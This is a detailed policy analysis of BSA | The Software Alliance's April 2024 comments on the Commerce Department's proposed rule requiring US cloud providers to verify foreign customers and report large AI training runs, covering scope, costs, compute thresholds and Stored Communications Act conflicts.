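# BSA's 2024 comments on the US proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report AI training

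## From the 2021 executive order to the January 2024 proposal

On April 25, 2024, BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association of software companies, filed ten pages of comments with the US Commerce Department on a proposed regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American cloud companies to check who their foreign customers are and tell the government when one of those customers trains a large AI model. BSA (2024) asked for eight changes, most of which would make the rule narrower or less burdensome, but did not ask the department to drop it.

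The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, wrote the proposal to carry out orders from two presidents. Donald Trump ordered the identity checks in 2021 because of foreign hackers, and Joe Biden added the requirement to report AI training in 2023.

### Who sells what in the cloud

The proposed rule covers one kind of cloud service, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processing, storage or networking and runs software they choose on it. A student who rents a small virtual server, installs an operating system and hosts a game for friends is using IaaS. So is a laboratory that rents thousands of chips to train a language model. In platform as a service (PaaS), the customer works with the provider's development tools. For example, a shop owner writes a booking app and uploads the code, and the provider manages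 the operating system and the database. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application that people use over the internet, such as webmail or Zoom.

The more control customers have over a machine, the more harm they can do with it. Someone who rents a bare server can install attack tools on it, while a video call user is limited to the features the provider offers. Trump's order and the proposed rule share a broad definition of IaaS that covers free trials as well as paid accounts, and parts of a shared machine as well as whole machines.

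The first footnote of BSA's filing lists 39 members, many of them application companies such as Adobe, DocuSign, Salesforce and Workday. Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, which rent out servers on a large scale, are also members, but Amazon and Google, which run two of the world's three largest IaaS businesses, are not. A few members are based abroad, including SAP in Germany and Shopify in Canada. BSA therefore represented a handful of companies that would have the rule's main duties and a larger number that probably wanted above all to stay outside it. That may be why its second request is a clear exclusion for PaaS and SaaS.

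### Trump's order of January 2021

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021) on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. His stated reason was that foreign hackers rent American servers, use them to steal data or attack critical infrastructure, then wipe the evidence and move to other servers before US officials can get information through legal process.

A hacker abroad can open an account under an invented name. By the time investigators trace an attack to the server and demand the customer's records from the provider, the hacker has abandoned the account and opened another elsewhere, and the records do not identify anyone. Tracing is harder still when the hacker goes through a foreign reseller, a non-US person who buys American IaaS and sells it on. The customer on the provider's books is then the reseller, who may never have asked the hacker for a name. BIS later added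 that these methods also make it harder for the government to identify the victims of an attack and help them defend their networks.

Trump's order contains no figures on how often this happens. O'Brien (2021), Trump's national security adviser, went much further on the day of the signing, stating that abuse of American IaaS had "played a role in every cyber incident during the last four years." That claim is too sweeping to take literally, and he gave no evidence for it. He did name two cases, the break-ins at the security firm FireEye and at SolarWinds, a maker of network management software whose updates hackers had used to reach its customers.

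In section 1 of the order, Trump told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring IaaS providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. Providers would keep records of the customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment and contact details, and of the internet addresses used to manage the account. The secretary could exempt a provider that followed good security practices, and had to avoid placing an "undue burden" on the industry. Section 2 covered special measures, which are Commerce orders banning or restricting cloud accounts for a foreign country's customers or for named foreign persons.

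The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. In this case, the emergency was the one declared in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

### The 2021 notice and BSA's first comments

Trump had given the Department of Commerce 180 days to propose the rules, so the deadline was mid-July 2021. The Biden administration inherited the task and missed the deadline. On September 24, 2021, Commerce published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice, which is a set of questions an agency issues before drafting a rule.

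Some of the questions concerned weak points in the scheme. The Department of Commerce asked whether providers could verify foreigners without, in practice, having to verify everybody, how they could catch people who sign up with fake names or fraudulent documents, and how the record-keeping would fit with European privacy law. It also asked how cloud companies differ from the firms covered by comparable rules elsewhere, such as the Treasury's customer checks and special measures for the financial industry. Banks have long had to "know their customer," and Commerce was considering how far that model would carry over to companies that rent out computers.

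Commerce received 21 comments. According to BIS's 2024 summary, commenters reported that providers collected no standard set of details from new customers, though most asked for an email address and a payment method. Most commenters expected the rules to be a burden, and many hoped to earn an exemption through good security practice. Others opposed exemptions as contrary to the order's purpose. Many wanted Commerce to interpret "provider" as broadly as possible to catch more abuse, while others wanted a narrow interpretation that excluded companies selling only PaaS and SaaS.

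Trump's executive order had listed national identification numbers among the records providers would have to keep, but BIS left them out of its proposal, citing public feedback that checking them would be unduly burdensome. BIS also clarified that the rule would not cover American providers' foreign subsidiaries, as several commenters had asked.

BSA (2021) filed its comments on October 25, the deadline, and was more hostile to the idea than it would be in 2024. Friedman (2021), in *Cloud Service Providers Argue for ‘Risk-Based Approach’ To Prevent Abuse*, quoted BSA as sceptical that the rules would "produce advantages that outweigh their costs." BSA argued that anyone skilled enough to launch attacks from American servers, often with a foreign government's backing, could also get around identity checks. Microsoft and Google Cloud had made their own case to Commerce about the security of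 their platforms and the damage regulation might do, so Microsoft was heard both directly and through BSA.

The evasion argument is somewhat convincing for state-backed groups but less so for ordinary criminals. It also does not settle whether better records would help investigators after an attack, which was the order's other aim. BIS noted in 2024 that some commenters thought savvy hackers would avoid verification, but did not answer them directly in its summary of the comments. BSA did not repeat the argument in its 2024 filing. By then it was working on the details of a rule it seems to have expected.

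### Biden's order of October 2023

President Biden expanded Commerce's task before the department had proposed anything. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was a long order on AI in general, dated October 30, 2023. (BSA misdates it October 20 in its filing.) Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Two of its provisions concerned cloud providers.

Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to propose requiring American IaaS providers to report whenever a foreign person does business with them to train a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The report would have to include at least the person's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers would have to send the same reports to the American provider, which would pass them on, and a reseller that refused could no longer sell the service. The secretary would decide which technical features put a model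 in this class and revise that decision as the technology changed.

Under section 4.2(d), providers would have to make sure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of any foreign customers who buy through them. This requirement, which has little to do with AI itself, would close a gap Trump complained about in 2021, when he wrote that resellers help foreign actors "evade detection."

In *House Document 118-75*, a message to Congress, Biden presented both provisions as further steps under the same cyber emergency that Trump had invoked. This matters for BSA's first request, that Commerce implement the two orders separately because their contexts and goals differ. The orders do differ overall, but the AI order's cloud provisions rested on the emergency over hacking, and one of them was mainly an anti-hacking measure.

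### What BIS proposed in January 2024

BIS published the proposed rule on January 29, 2024, about two and a half years after Trump's deadline. The Department of Commerce set it out in eleven sections, numbered 7.300 to 7.310, a few of which deal with definitions and other housekeeping. These are the working parts:

| Part | Section | What it would do | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification program (CIP) | 7.302 | Each provider writes and follows procedures for collecting customers' details and verifying who its foreign customers are | Trump's order, section 1 |
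| Reseller duties | 7.303 | Providers deal only with foreign resellers that run a CIP of the same standard | Biden's order, section 4.2(d) |
| Certification | 7.304 | Providers describe their CIPs to Commerce and certify each year that they have updated them | BIS's own addition |
| Exemption | 7.306 | A provider with an approved abuse deterrence program (ADP), a security program against misuse of its service, escapes the CIP duties | Trump's order, section 1(c); for resellers, Biden's order, section 4.2(d) |
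| Special measures | 7.307 | Commerce may ban or restrict accounts for a foreign country's customers or for named foreign persons | Trump's order, section 2 |
| AI training reports | 7.308 | Providers report foreign customers' training of certain large AI models | Biden's order, section 4.2(c) |
| Penalties | 7.309 | Violators face civil or criminal penalties | IEEPA, the statute behind both orders |

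Under the proposal, an American provider renting servers to a start-up in Brazil would collect the start-up's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and record the IP addresses the start-up used to access or manage its account. The provider would collect the same details from American customers to work out which customers were foreign, but would only have to verify the foreign ones. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to check any foreign beneficial owner, which BIS defined as an individual who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had "substantial control" over it. BIS did not prescribe a verification method. A provider could use documents, other evidence or both, as long as it formed a reasonable belief about the customer's true identity.

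If the start-up went to a reseller in Portugal instead, the reseller would have to run equivalent checks, and the American provider would have to stop dealing with it if it didn't. An American reseller would itself count as a provider, though it could adopt the CIP of the company whose servers it sells.

If the start-up used those servers to train a large model covered by the proposed rule, a provider that knew or had reason to know this would have to report the start-up's identity and the training run to Commerce. BIS proposed to publish the technical test for such models later, so providers could not yet tell exactly which training runs would count. BSA objected to this and argued that the reports would conflict with the Stored Communications Act (SCA), the US law that limits when communications and cloud providers may give customer records to the government.

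Special measures would follow a different process, in which Commerce could open an investigation on its own initiative or after a referral from another agency or a provider. The secretary would consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence, then publish a decision that would take effect 30 days later. Under Trump's order, Commerce may not impose any special measure until 180 days after it issues the final customer identification rules.

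Trump's order did not specify penalties, and BIS took them from IEEPA. A company that knowingly broke the rule could face criminal charges, while an unintentional breach would more likely bring a civil penalty.

BIS expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule. It accepted comments on the proposal until April 29, 2024, and BSA submitted its comments four days before the deadline.

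## April 2024: BSA's requests on scope, customer identification and penalties

BIS received nearly 500 comments on the proposed rule, according to *BSA Submits Comments on Commerce's Rulemaking, Addresses Foreign Ownership* (Friedman, 2024), compared with 21 on the 2021 notice. BSA went through the rule almost section by section and usually requested a specific change. Most of its requests were unrelated to AI.

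### Which services and customers the rule would cover

The definition of IaaS in § 7.301 depends on whether the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined, including operating systems and applications." BSA read this as excluding PaaS and SaaS, and asked BIS to add a sentence excluding both by name. It argued that hackers can do little with predefined software, that reports from PaaS and SaaS companies would be of limited value, and that European and Asian competitors would not face the same requirements.

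BSA's reading is sound for SaaS, since someone who edits a spreadsheet in a browser is running the provider's program. It is harder to defend for PaaS, because the customer brings code. The shop owner who uploads a booking app is running an application that nobody predefined, and a fraudster could upload a fake bank login page in the same way. BSA answered that the platform itself is predefined, but the test in § 7.301 concerns the software that the customer puts on it. BIS also included "managed" services, in which the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance, which describes much of PaaS. BSA called its request a clarification, but it would probably have removed services that the rule covered.

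BSA still had good reason to want clear limits on the definition. In the preamble, the explanation published with the rule, BIS wrote that the definition includes every service in which customers do not control the hardware but contract with someone else for access to it. Taken literally, that includes webmail. BIS gave content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services and domain name resolution as examples.

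BSA did not discuss those examples, but other groups did. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centers and other mostly small and medium-sized companies, objected that customers of a content delivery network choose what it stores but cannot run an operating system on it. The coalition also pointed to a 2022 comment in which the Motion Picture Association had stretched the definition to domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include major IaaS providers, argued that covering these services would indirectly regulate the flow of information across borders. IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind the rule, bars the president from regulating that flow.

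BSA's wording would have settled how to classify Zoom and DocuSign. Some other services would have remained hard to classify, because BSA defined PaaS as a service provided "primarily" for the use of the provider's integrated tools. In a managed machine-learning service, for example, the customer may supply the training code while the provider runs the chips, and a lawyer could argue either that this is PaaS or that it isn't.

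BSA also asked Commerce to consider a carve-out for lower-risk governments, though it did not name any or suggest a test. The idea has some merit, because a Danish ministry is unlikely to hack anyone, and a provider would struggle to decide which individual has "substantial control" over it, as the beneficial-owner check requires. But the provider would still have to confirm that the customer really was the ministry. Under BIS's proposed § 7.306, the secretary could already exempt a "specific type of Account or lessee" that follows good security practice.

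### Whether identity checks would work

BIS justified identity checks largely by their use after an attack. In § 7.300, it listed keeping records that law enforcement can request as the first purpose and preventing attacks as the second. BIS believed that many providers already collected most of the required details, so the rule would mainly set a minimum for other providers. It refused to exempt small companies because attackers could use them to reach the wider network. But it admitted that it could not say how many attacks involved IaaS or put a dollar value on the rule's benefits.

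Critics focused on whether the identity checks would prevent misuse. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, predicted in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that hackers would use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy verified accounts from criminals. It doubted that the checks would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state-backed hackers who used valid accounts and stayed inside some victims' networks for at least five years. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), expected the checks to be "a mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state hackers. It thought others might recruit Americans to open accounts for them.

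The Internet Infrastructure Coalition relied on a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. But the coalition also quoted the committee as saying it had seen no rigorous studies of the trade-offs, so this conclusion was a judgment.

For an ordinary criminal, though, a stolen identity is an added expense and gives investigators one more thing to trace. ITIF questioned whether the records would help investigators at all, because the useful details vary from case to case.

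### What the checks would cost

BSA's main complaint was that providers would have to check all their customers to find the foreign ones. BSA was right, and this makes a large difference to the cost. Although BIS wrote in the preamble that providers need not verify Americans, § 7.302 exempts an account only if the provider "verifies" that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons, and it requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be American. ITIF explained that otherwise a foreign hacker could simply claim to be American.

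BIS assumed that each new account would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or about $39, and that each firm would have 100 to 1,000 such accounts a year. Its low estimate covers 25 core providers. Its high estimate covers 1,837 firms, because it adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which BIS thought the rule would not affect. The total comes to between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. (BIS took the two ends from tables with different discount rates, but this hardly matters.)

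A thousand new accounts a year is implausibly few for a large cloud company. The table below uses BIS's cost per account to illustrate the cost for a hypothetical provider with a million new accounts a year, 300,000 of them foreign.

| Accounts that staff check | Number | Staff hours | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's highest assumption for one firm | 1,000 | 330 | $39,000 |
| Foreign customers only | 300,000 | 99,000 | $11.7 million |
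| All customers | 1,000,000 | 330,000 | $38.9 million |
| All customers, if software clears 95 percent | 50,000 | 16,500 | $1.9 million, plus the software |

If staff checked everyone, this one provider would spend about 144 times BIS's low estimate for the whole industry. The last row is a reason for caution about BSA's argument, because although BSA described staff manually evaluating documents in different languages, BIS would let providers verify customers without documents, and a company of this size would automate what it could. It is uncertain how much it could automate, and ITIF thought verification would remain manual where customers lack electronic IDs.

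BIS's estimate of set-up costs also looks low. It allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440, to develop a CIP, and its tables include no engineers or software. An unnamed member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and upwards of $1 million. This is only one company's figure, but unlike BIS's, it includes engineering. The coalition also made a comparison with banks, which reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. That comparison is less helpful, because a bank taking on a corporate client has much more to investigate than a company renting out a small server.

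BIS had asked for comments on its estimates, but BSA gave no figures of its own, even though members such as Microsoft, Oracle and IBM presumably know how many accounts they open.

### Six changes to customer identification

The most convincing of BSA's six CIP requests is also the smallest. Section 7.302 would require providers to obtain the location "from which the IaaS product will be used." BSA replied that one customer may use a service from dozens of places at once. A hacker could also give a false location. Investigators would have lost very little if the requirement had been deleted, because providers would separately record the IP addresses that customers use to manage their accounts. Those addresses are better evidence, even though a proxy can disguise them.

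BSA also wanted customers to have access to their accounts while the provider verifies them. BIS contradicted itself on this point. One paragraph of § 7.302 requires verification "prior to opening the Account," while the next requires providers to set terms for using an account during verification, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. BIS also asked the public whether to allow early access, so it had probably not decided.

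BSA feared that customers who had to wait would go to foreign providers, and it raised this concern with many of its requests. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) quotes Amazon making a similar argument about the whole rule. The concern is reasonable, but BSA offered no evidence of how many customers would leave. It also proposed no limits on unverified accounts. Hackers who abandon servers quickly could do their work before the check was finished, so BIS's restricted access seems the better compromise.

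Third, BSA asked Commerce to drop two items from the form that providers would send it under § 7.304: a description of their foreign customer bases and their total number of customers. BSA argued that specific people carry out attacks, not "customer bases," and that the demand would weaken American objections when other governments seek broad information from companies. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that Microsoft wanted BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" more generally. The diplomatic point is fair, but Commerce would use the forms under § 7.305 to decide which providers to inspect, and it is hard to judge a provider's risk without knowing its size or where it does business. BSA did not ask Commerce to drop some more intrusive items, including a list of all foreign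 resellers and details of each unverified foreign account.

BSA also objected to certifying CIPs every year and wanted to notify Commerce only of significant changes. It warned that the department would have to hire "numerous employees" to read forms containing little new information. BIS put the government's costs at $409,200, but its published inputs (500 notifications, each taking two officials ten hours at $102.30 an hour) multiply to $1,023,000. That is about 10,000 hours of work, or roughly five full-time employees. Certification accounts for only about 4 percent of BIS's high estimate of companies' costs. Providers would also have to confirm on the yearly form that they had reviewed their CIPs against new threats and tracked failed verifications, whereas under BSA's proposal a provider that never reviewed its CIP again would have nothing to report.

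BSA's complaint about resellers was partly justified. Under § 7.303, a provider must take steps to close a foreign reseller's account if it receives evidence that the reseller has no working CIP or is not making good-faith efforts to prevent abuse. BSA argued that providers cannot see inside a reseller's business and so cannot judge its good faith. But the duty begins only when the provider receives evidence, so it requires less monitoring than BSA implied. If BIS deleted it, a provider could keep supplying a reseller that had a perfect CIP on paper but ignored every complaint of abuse. Defining good faith would have been a better remedy. BSA had a stronger objection to another clause, which requires a provider to end the relationship within 30 days if continuing it "otherwise increases the risk" of misuse, because almost any reseller increases that risk a little.

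BSA's weakest request was on records. BIS wanted providers to keep them for at least two years after an account is closed or last used, so that law enforcement could still get them. BSA wanted to require no more than 90 days. It cited guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce agency, that organizations should keep personal information only as long as necessary. But that guidance doesn't settle how long is necessary, and BSA never explained why 90 days would be enough for an investigation. Victims often discover break-ins late, and by then the records could be gone, which is the problem Trump's order was meant to solve. BSA was right that stored identity documents attract thieves, though BIS would let providers keep a description of a document instead of a copy.

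### Exemptions for abuse deterrence programs

To qualify for the exemption in § 7.306, a provider would have to list "red flags," such as suspicious account activity, watch for them, respond to them and keep the list up to date. The secretary would decide whether the provider's program was good enough, partly by judging whether its handling of red flags was "sufficiently robust." The secretary would also consider cooperation with law enforcement.

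BSA welcomed the idea of exemptions but found the standards vague. It preferred a "self-serve exemption," under which a provider that met listed standards, such as ISO cybersecurity certifications, would be exempt without applying. This would be quick and predictable, but such certifications mainly concern how well a company protects its own information. A provider with secure systems can still rent servers to criminals. Trump's order also has the secretary consult other agencies on exemptions, and BSA did not explain how that would work without applications.

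If BIS insisted on applications, BSA wanted four safeguards:

- a deadline for Commerce's decision
- exemption from the CIP duties while the application is pending
- written documentation of any denial or revocation
- a chance to appeal or fix the problem

These requests are much stronger than the self-serve proposal. BIS had set no deadline and could revoke an exemption "at any time," which would suddenly put a provider without a CIP in violation. CCIA and ITIF also complained about this, and CCIA expected many companies to build a CIP they thought ineffective rather than take that risk.

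The Institute for Security and Technology, which was studying how ADPs could work, wanted ADPs to be the normal route and CIPs the alternative. Much like BSA, it asked for minimum standards and a fair process for revocation. It suggested pausing the one-year deadline for setting up a CIP while a provider made a good-faith effort to establish an ADP. That is somewhat safer than BSA's version, under which even a poor application would exempt a provider immediately and until Commerce rejected it.

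### Special measures and penalties

The secretary would have to weigh several factors listed in § 7.307 before restricting accounts for a whole country or for named foreigners. BSA wanted the secretary to also weigh whether the government had exhausted diplomacy and whether the measure would push customers to foreign cloud services, hurting the economy and making attacks harder to detect.

The second factor adds little, because BIS already required the secretary to consider any "significant competitive disadvantage" for American providers, as well as effects on national security and law enforcement investigations. The diplomacy factor is more useful. For named foreigners, the secretary would have to ask whether milder action would be enough, but BIS included no such question for whole countries, where a ban would affect far more innocent customers. Requiring the secretary to consider diplomacy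 would fill that gap. But BSA also argued that the secretary should exhaust other options first, and a hostile government could exploit that by dragging out talks.

BSA's last request was to remove the criminal penalties in § 7.309, which go up to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. It called them disproportionate and said the civil penalties, up to $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, were "more than sufficient." It did not mention that the criminal penalties apply only to people who break the rule "willfully." Even if BIS had removed them from the rule, prosecutors could still have brought charges under IEEPA, which makes it a crime to willfully violate regulations issued under it and sets the same maximum penalties.

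BSA might have achieved more by asking BIS to be consistent about who risks criminal penalties. BIS warned in the preamble that "intentionally or knowingly" breaking the rule could lead to such penalties, but § 7.309 uses the word "willfully," which in criminal law usually means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. A compliance officer who knowingly opens an account before verification, believing that § 7.302 allows it, might meet the preamble's standard but not the one in § 7.309.

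## April 2024: BSA's requests on AI training reports

Under the customer identification rules, a provider would keep most of its information about foreign customers in its own files until investigators asked for it. Section 7.308 would apply to far fewer customers, but the provider would have to send their details to Commerce without being asked. BSA wanted to change which models were covered, who had to report and what the reports contained.

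### What a provider would report

A provider would have to file a report whenever it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. BIS defined a covered transaction as one by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. In one of its four examples, a foreign company signs an agreement to train such a model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. The investor would have to report the transaction if it had reason to believe that the foreign company would use the credits to train such a model.

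BIS took its definition of knowledge from its export control regulations, which include awareness that something is highly probable. BIS could infer such awareness from a company's "willful avoidance of facts," so a provider could not escape the duty by refusing to look. Providers would also have to describe on their CIP certification forms the tools they use to detect such training runs, which suggests that BIS expected them to search.

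The provider would have to file within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. Because BIS counted proposed deals as transactions, the report could be due well before training started. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to the American provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. An approved ADP would not exempt a provider from these reporting requirements.

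The first half of the report would contain largely the same details about the customer and its beneficial owners as a CIP collects. The second half would describe the training run:

- the estimated number of arithmetic operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the type of AI chip
- policies for protecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs
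- any security or insider incidents in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to model weights or source code

### One rule or two

BSA first asked for separate rules to implement the two executive orders. It argued that Trump's order was about the misuse of American servers, while Biden's was largely about their legitimate use. A French company renting chips to train a chatbot would be an example of legitimate use. BSA did not oppose identity checks for AI developers, and wrote that they could play "an important role" if aimed at the most capable models.

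In a joint letter, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and several other associations also wanted customer identification and AI reporting split into two rules, to leave more time for the legal and technical problems of reporting. They also suggested limiting the reports to customers from "countries of concern" to avoid straining relations with allies. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advised BIS to proceed with only the customer identification rules for now.

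The case for separating AI reports from customer identification was good, but it was more practical than legal, since Biden had based both of his cloud provisions on the same hacking emergency as Trump's order. Commerce had consulted the public about customer identification in 2021, but not about AI reports. Biden had given it only 90 days to propose the reporting rule, and it published the proposal without the technical test on which the reports depended.

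Customer identification would have had to come before AI training reports, because a provider that doesn't know which of its customers are foreign can't tell whose training runs to report. BSA did not address this order. SIIA wanted abuse deterrence programs instead of customer identification programs, which would have left the AI reports without the identity checks that make them reliable.

### Which models would count

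BIS's definition covers models with capabilities that could help with cyberattacks. BIS listed social engineering and generating misinformation among these capabilities. The model must also either meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model," which include having at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), or have other "technical parameters of concern." Any model that met the conditions BIS planned to publish later would count.

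The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, thought this would cover nearly every generative model. CDT (2024) noted that a model can produce misleading text or images without being able to code. BSA called "technical parameters of concern" imprecise and argued that BIS had not shown that a model's parameter count measures its risk. It added that providers usually cannot tell whether a customer's model will be good at producing misinformation.

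BSA did not mention another problem. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, which includes fine-tuning (a short extra round of training that adapts an existing model). A foreign start-up might therefore have triggered a report by renting eight chips for an afternoon to fine-tune a downloaded model with 70 billion parameters.

BSA asked for a compute threshold, "for example" 10^26 operations. It conceded that a threshold would miss powerful smaller models and catch some harmless uses, because providers cannot tell what customers do with large amounts of compute. But it considered a number more objective than BIS's criteria. BIS had already written in the preamble that its later conditions "may include" a threshold for the compute used to pre-train a model, so BSA was mostly asking it to commit to one sooner.

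BSA took the figure from Biden's order but used only one of the relevant test's two requirements. Until Commerce sets its own conditions, section 4.2(c)(iii) (Federal Register, 2023) covers a model if it requires more than 10^26 operations and is trained on a cluster in a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

The difference is larger than it looks. Suppose a chip has a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations per second but achieves 4 × 10^14 in practice. It then performs about 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day, so 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days.

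| Chips in one data center | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Cluster's theoretical maximum per second | Over 10^26 operations | Meets the order's full interim test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 | 10^19 | Yes | No |
| 50,000 | 58 | 5 × 10^19 | Yes | No |
| 100,000 | 29 | 10^20 | Yes | Yes |
| 200,000 | 14 | 2 × 10^20 | Yes | Yes |

A developer whose training run went slightly past the threshold could avoid the interim test by using half as many chips for twice as long. BSA's simpler version would have closed this loophole, so BSA was, perhaps unintentionally, requesting a stricter rule on this point than the president's default.

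Either version would have spared small customers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 2.9 million chip-days cost about $139 million. Customers who spend that much are large companies or governments, and a provider will already know a lot about them.

Providers could also measure the compute fairly easily. Heim and Egan pointed out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that providers can monitor each customer's usage through standard billing. From the number of chips and hours, a provider can calculate the most operations a customer could have performed. It cannot tell from the bill whether 100,000 chips spent a month training one model, training 40 smaller ones or answering chatbot users' questions. It also cannot see what the customer rents from competitors. Heavy usage is therefore a good reason to ask the customer what the chips are being used for.

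BSA did not quite settle what the threshold should measure. It wanted reports when a foreign customer gains access to a large amount of compute in one part of its filing, and when a model meets the threshold in another. A provider could apply the first version using its own records, but that version would also cover companies that only run chatbots. The provider would have to rely largely on information from the customer to apply the second.

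A more serious objection is that a compute threshold misses some models. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), written in October about a later BIS proposal, the think tank ITIF called compute "a poor measure of AI model risk" and recommended thresholds based on performance. Performance is closer to what the government cares about, but BIS wanted reports within 15 days of a deal, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Compute is one of the few things a customer and provider can estimate in advance.

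A fixed compute threshold would also become outdated. As developers learn to do more with less compute, dangerous models can fall below it, and as chips get cheaper, ordinary models will increasingly exceed it. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted BIS to set a threshold and then adjust it. BSA complained that revisions would leave providers without predictable benchmarks, but BIS could have addressed this by announcing changes well in advance.

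### The Stored Communications Act

BSA's main legal objection was that the reports would force providers to break the Stored Communications Act (SCA). Section 2702(a)(3), in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* chapter, forbids companies that offer a "remote computing service" to the public from knowingly giving customer records to any governmental entity, unless an exception applies. The SCA defines a remote computing service as computer storage or processing, which is very close to BIS's definition of IaaS.

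The main exception is for legal process. The government must obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on what it wants, under section 2703, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. The next step is to match the contents of BIS's reports to these categories:

| Information in the report | Kind of data under the SCA | What the government would need |
|---|---|---|
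| Name, address, telephone number, means of payment | Basic subscriber information | Subpoena |
| IP addresses and times of access | Basic subscriber information according to BSA; CDT thought it might have more protection | Subpoena, or possibly a court order |
| Operations, dates, training and security practices | Other customer records | Court order |
| Anything that reveals the substance of a communication | Contents | Warrant, according to BSA |

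BIS proposed to collect all of this without any legal process. The last row is the weakest part of the argument because an estimate of how many operations a customer will use is hardly the content of a message. BSA also simplified the law, since the U.S. Code lets the government obtain some contents with a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer first.

BSA's argument about court orders, though, was stronger than BSA made it sound. A court can issue such an order only if the government shows that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. Training an AI model is not a crime, so Commerce could not have fixed the problem by seeking an order for each routine report.

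Two days before BSA filed, Salgado and Litt (2024) made the same basic argument about the conflict in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*. Salgado had run Google's responses to law enforcement and Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, so the objection also came from outside industry. They anticipated the reply that IEEPA authorizes the reports, and argued that a general emergency law from the 1970s does not override a later and more specific statute. They also argued that Congress could have written an exception for declared emergencies into the SCA but did not. The SCA's own emergency exception covers only a danger of death or serious injury.

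CDT cited their article and reached the same conclusion, but asked for a stronger remedy than BSA did. It wanted Commerce to drop the mandatory disclosures or limit them to companies not covered by the SCA. If Commerce did neither, CDT wanted it to explain in detail why the disclosures were lawful. CDT had no such objection to the customer identification records, because providers would keep those themselves.

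BIS did not address the SCA in its proposal. The preamble responds to comments about European and Californian privacy law with a general assurance that the rule fits "national and international obligations" on data protection.

Requiring customers' consent may have been the best way to avoid a conflict with the SCA. The U.S. Code allows a provider to disclose records "with the lawful consent of the customer or subscriber." CDT wrote that this exception did not apply, and it was right about BIS's draft, which did not require providers to obtain consent. But BIS could have added that requirement for very large rentals. It already wanted CIPs to cover how providers notify customers about disclosures, and a customer spending $139 million will sign a detailed contract anyway. A court might still doubt that consent is valid when a regulation makes it a condition of service. But because BIS had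 this option, the SCA was a much weaker objection to AI reporting in general than to § 7.308 as written, against which it was strong.

### Letting customers report themselves

BSA suggested instead that foreign customers report to the US government themselves. They would disclose only their amount of compute, and the provider would check that they had filed the report. The SCA restricts what providers disclose but does not stop customers from disclosing their own information, so this would probably have avoided the conflict. It would also have spared providers most of the work.

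BSA did not discuss what would happen if a customer lied. A developer could report half of the compute it planned to use, and the provider would still meet its obligation by checking that a report existed. Under § 7.309, false statements to Commerce would be a violation, and BIS noted that a separate federal law punishes them with up to five years in prison. But these penalties would not deter a company with no staff or property within reach of American courts. Under BIS's proposal, an American provider would be responsible for the report, so the government could hold that provider to account.

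A customer that filed nothing would be easier to stop, as long as the provider tracked its usage and refused to continue service without a report. BIS could have dealt with many false reports in a similar way, by requiring customers to show providers the figure they had declared. The provider would compare that figure with the customer's bills and cut off service if they didn't match, without sending the government any records. A customer that split its training between two providers could still lie without being caught.

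### Information that providers lack

BSA also objected that § 7.308 would require providers to report information they don't have. Many limit their access to customers' data for privacy and security, and their contracts or local laws may forbid them to look at it. They generally would not know whether someone had stolen a customer's model weights, particularly if the theft happened three years earlier on another company's servers. A provider would still have to certify that its report was "true, correct, and complete."

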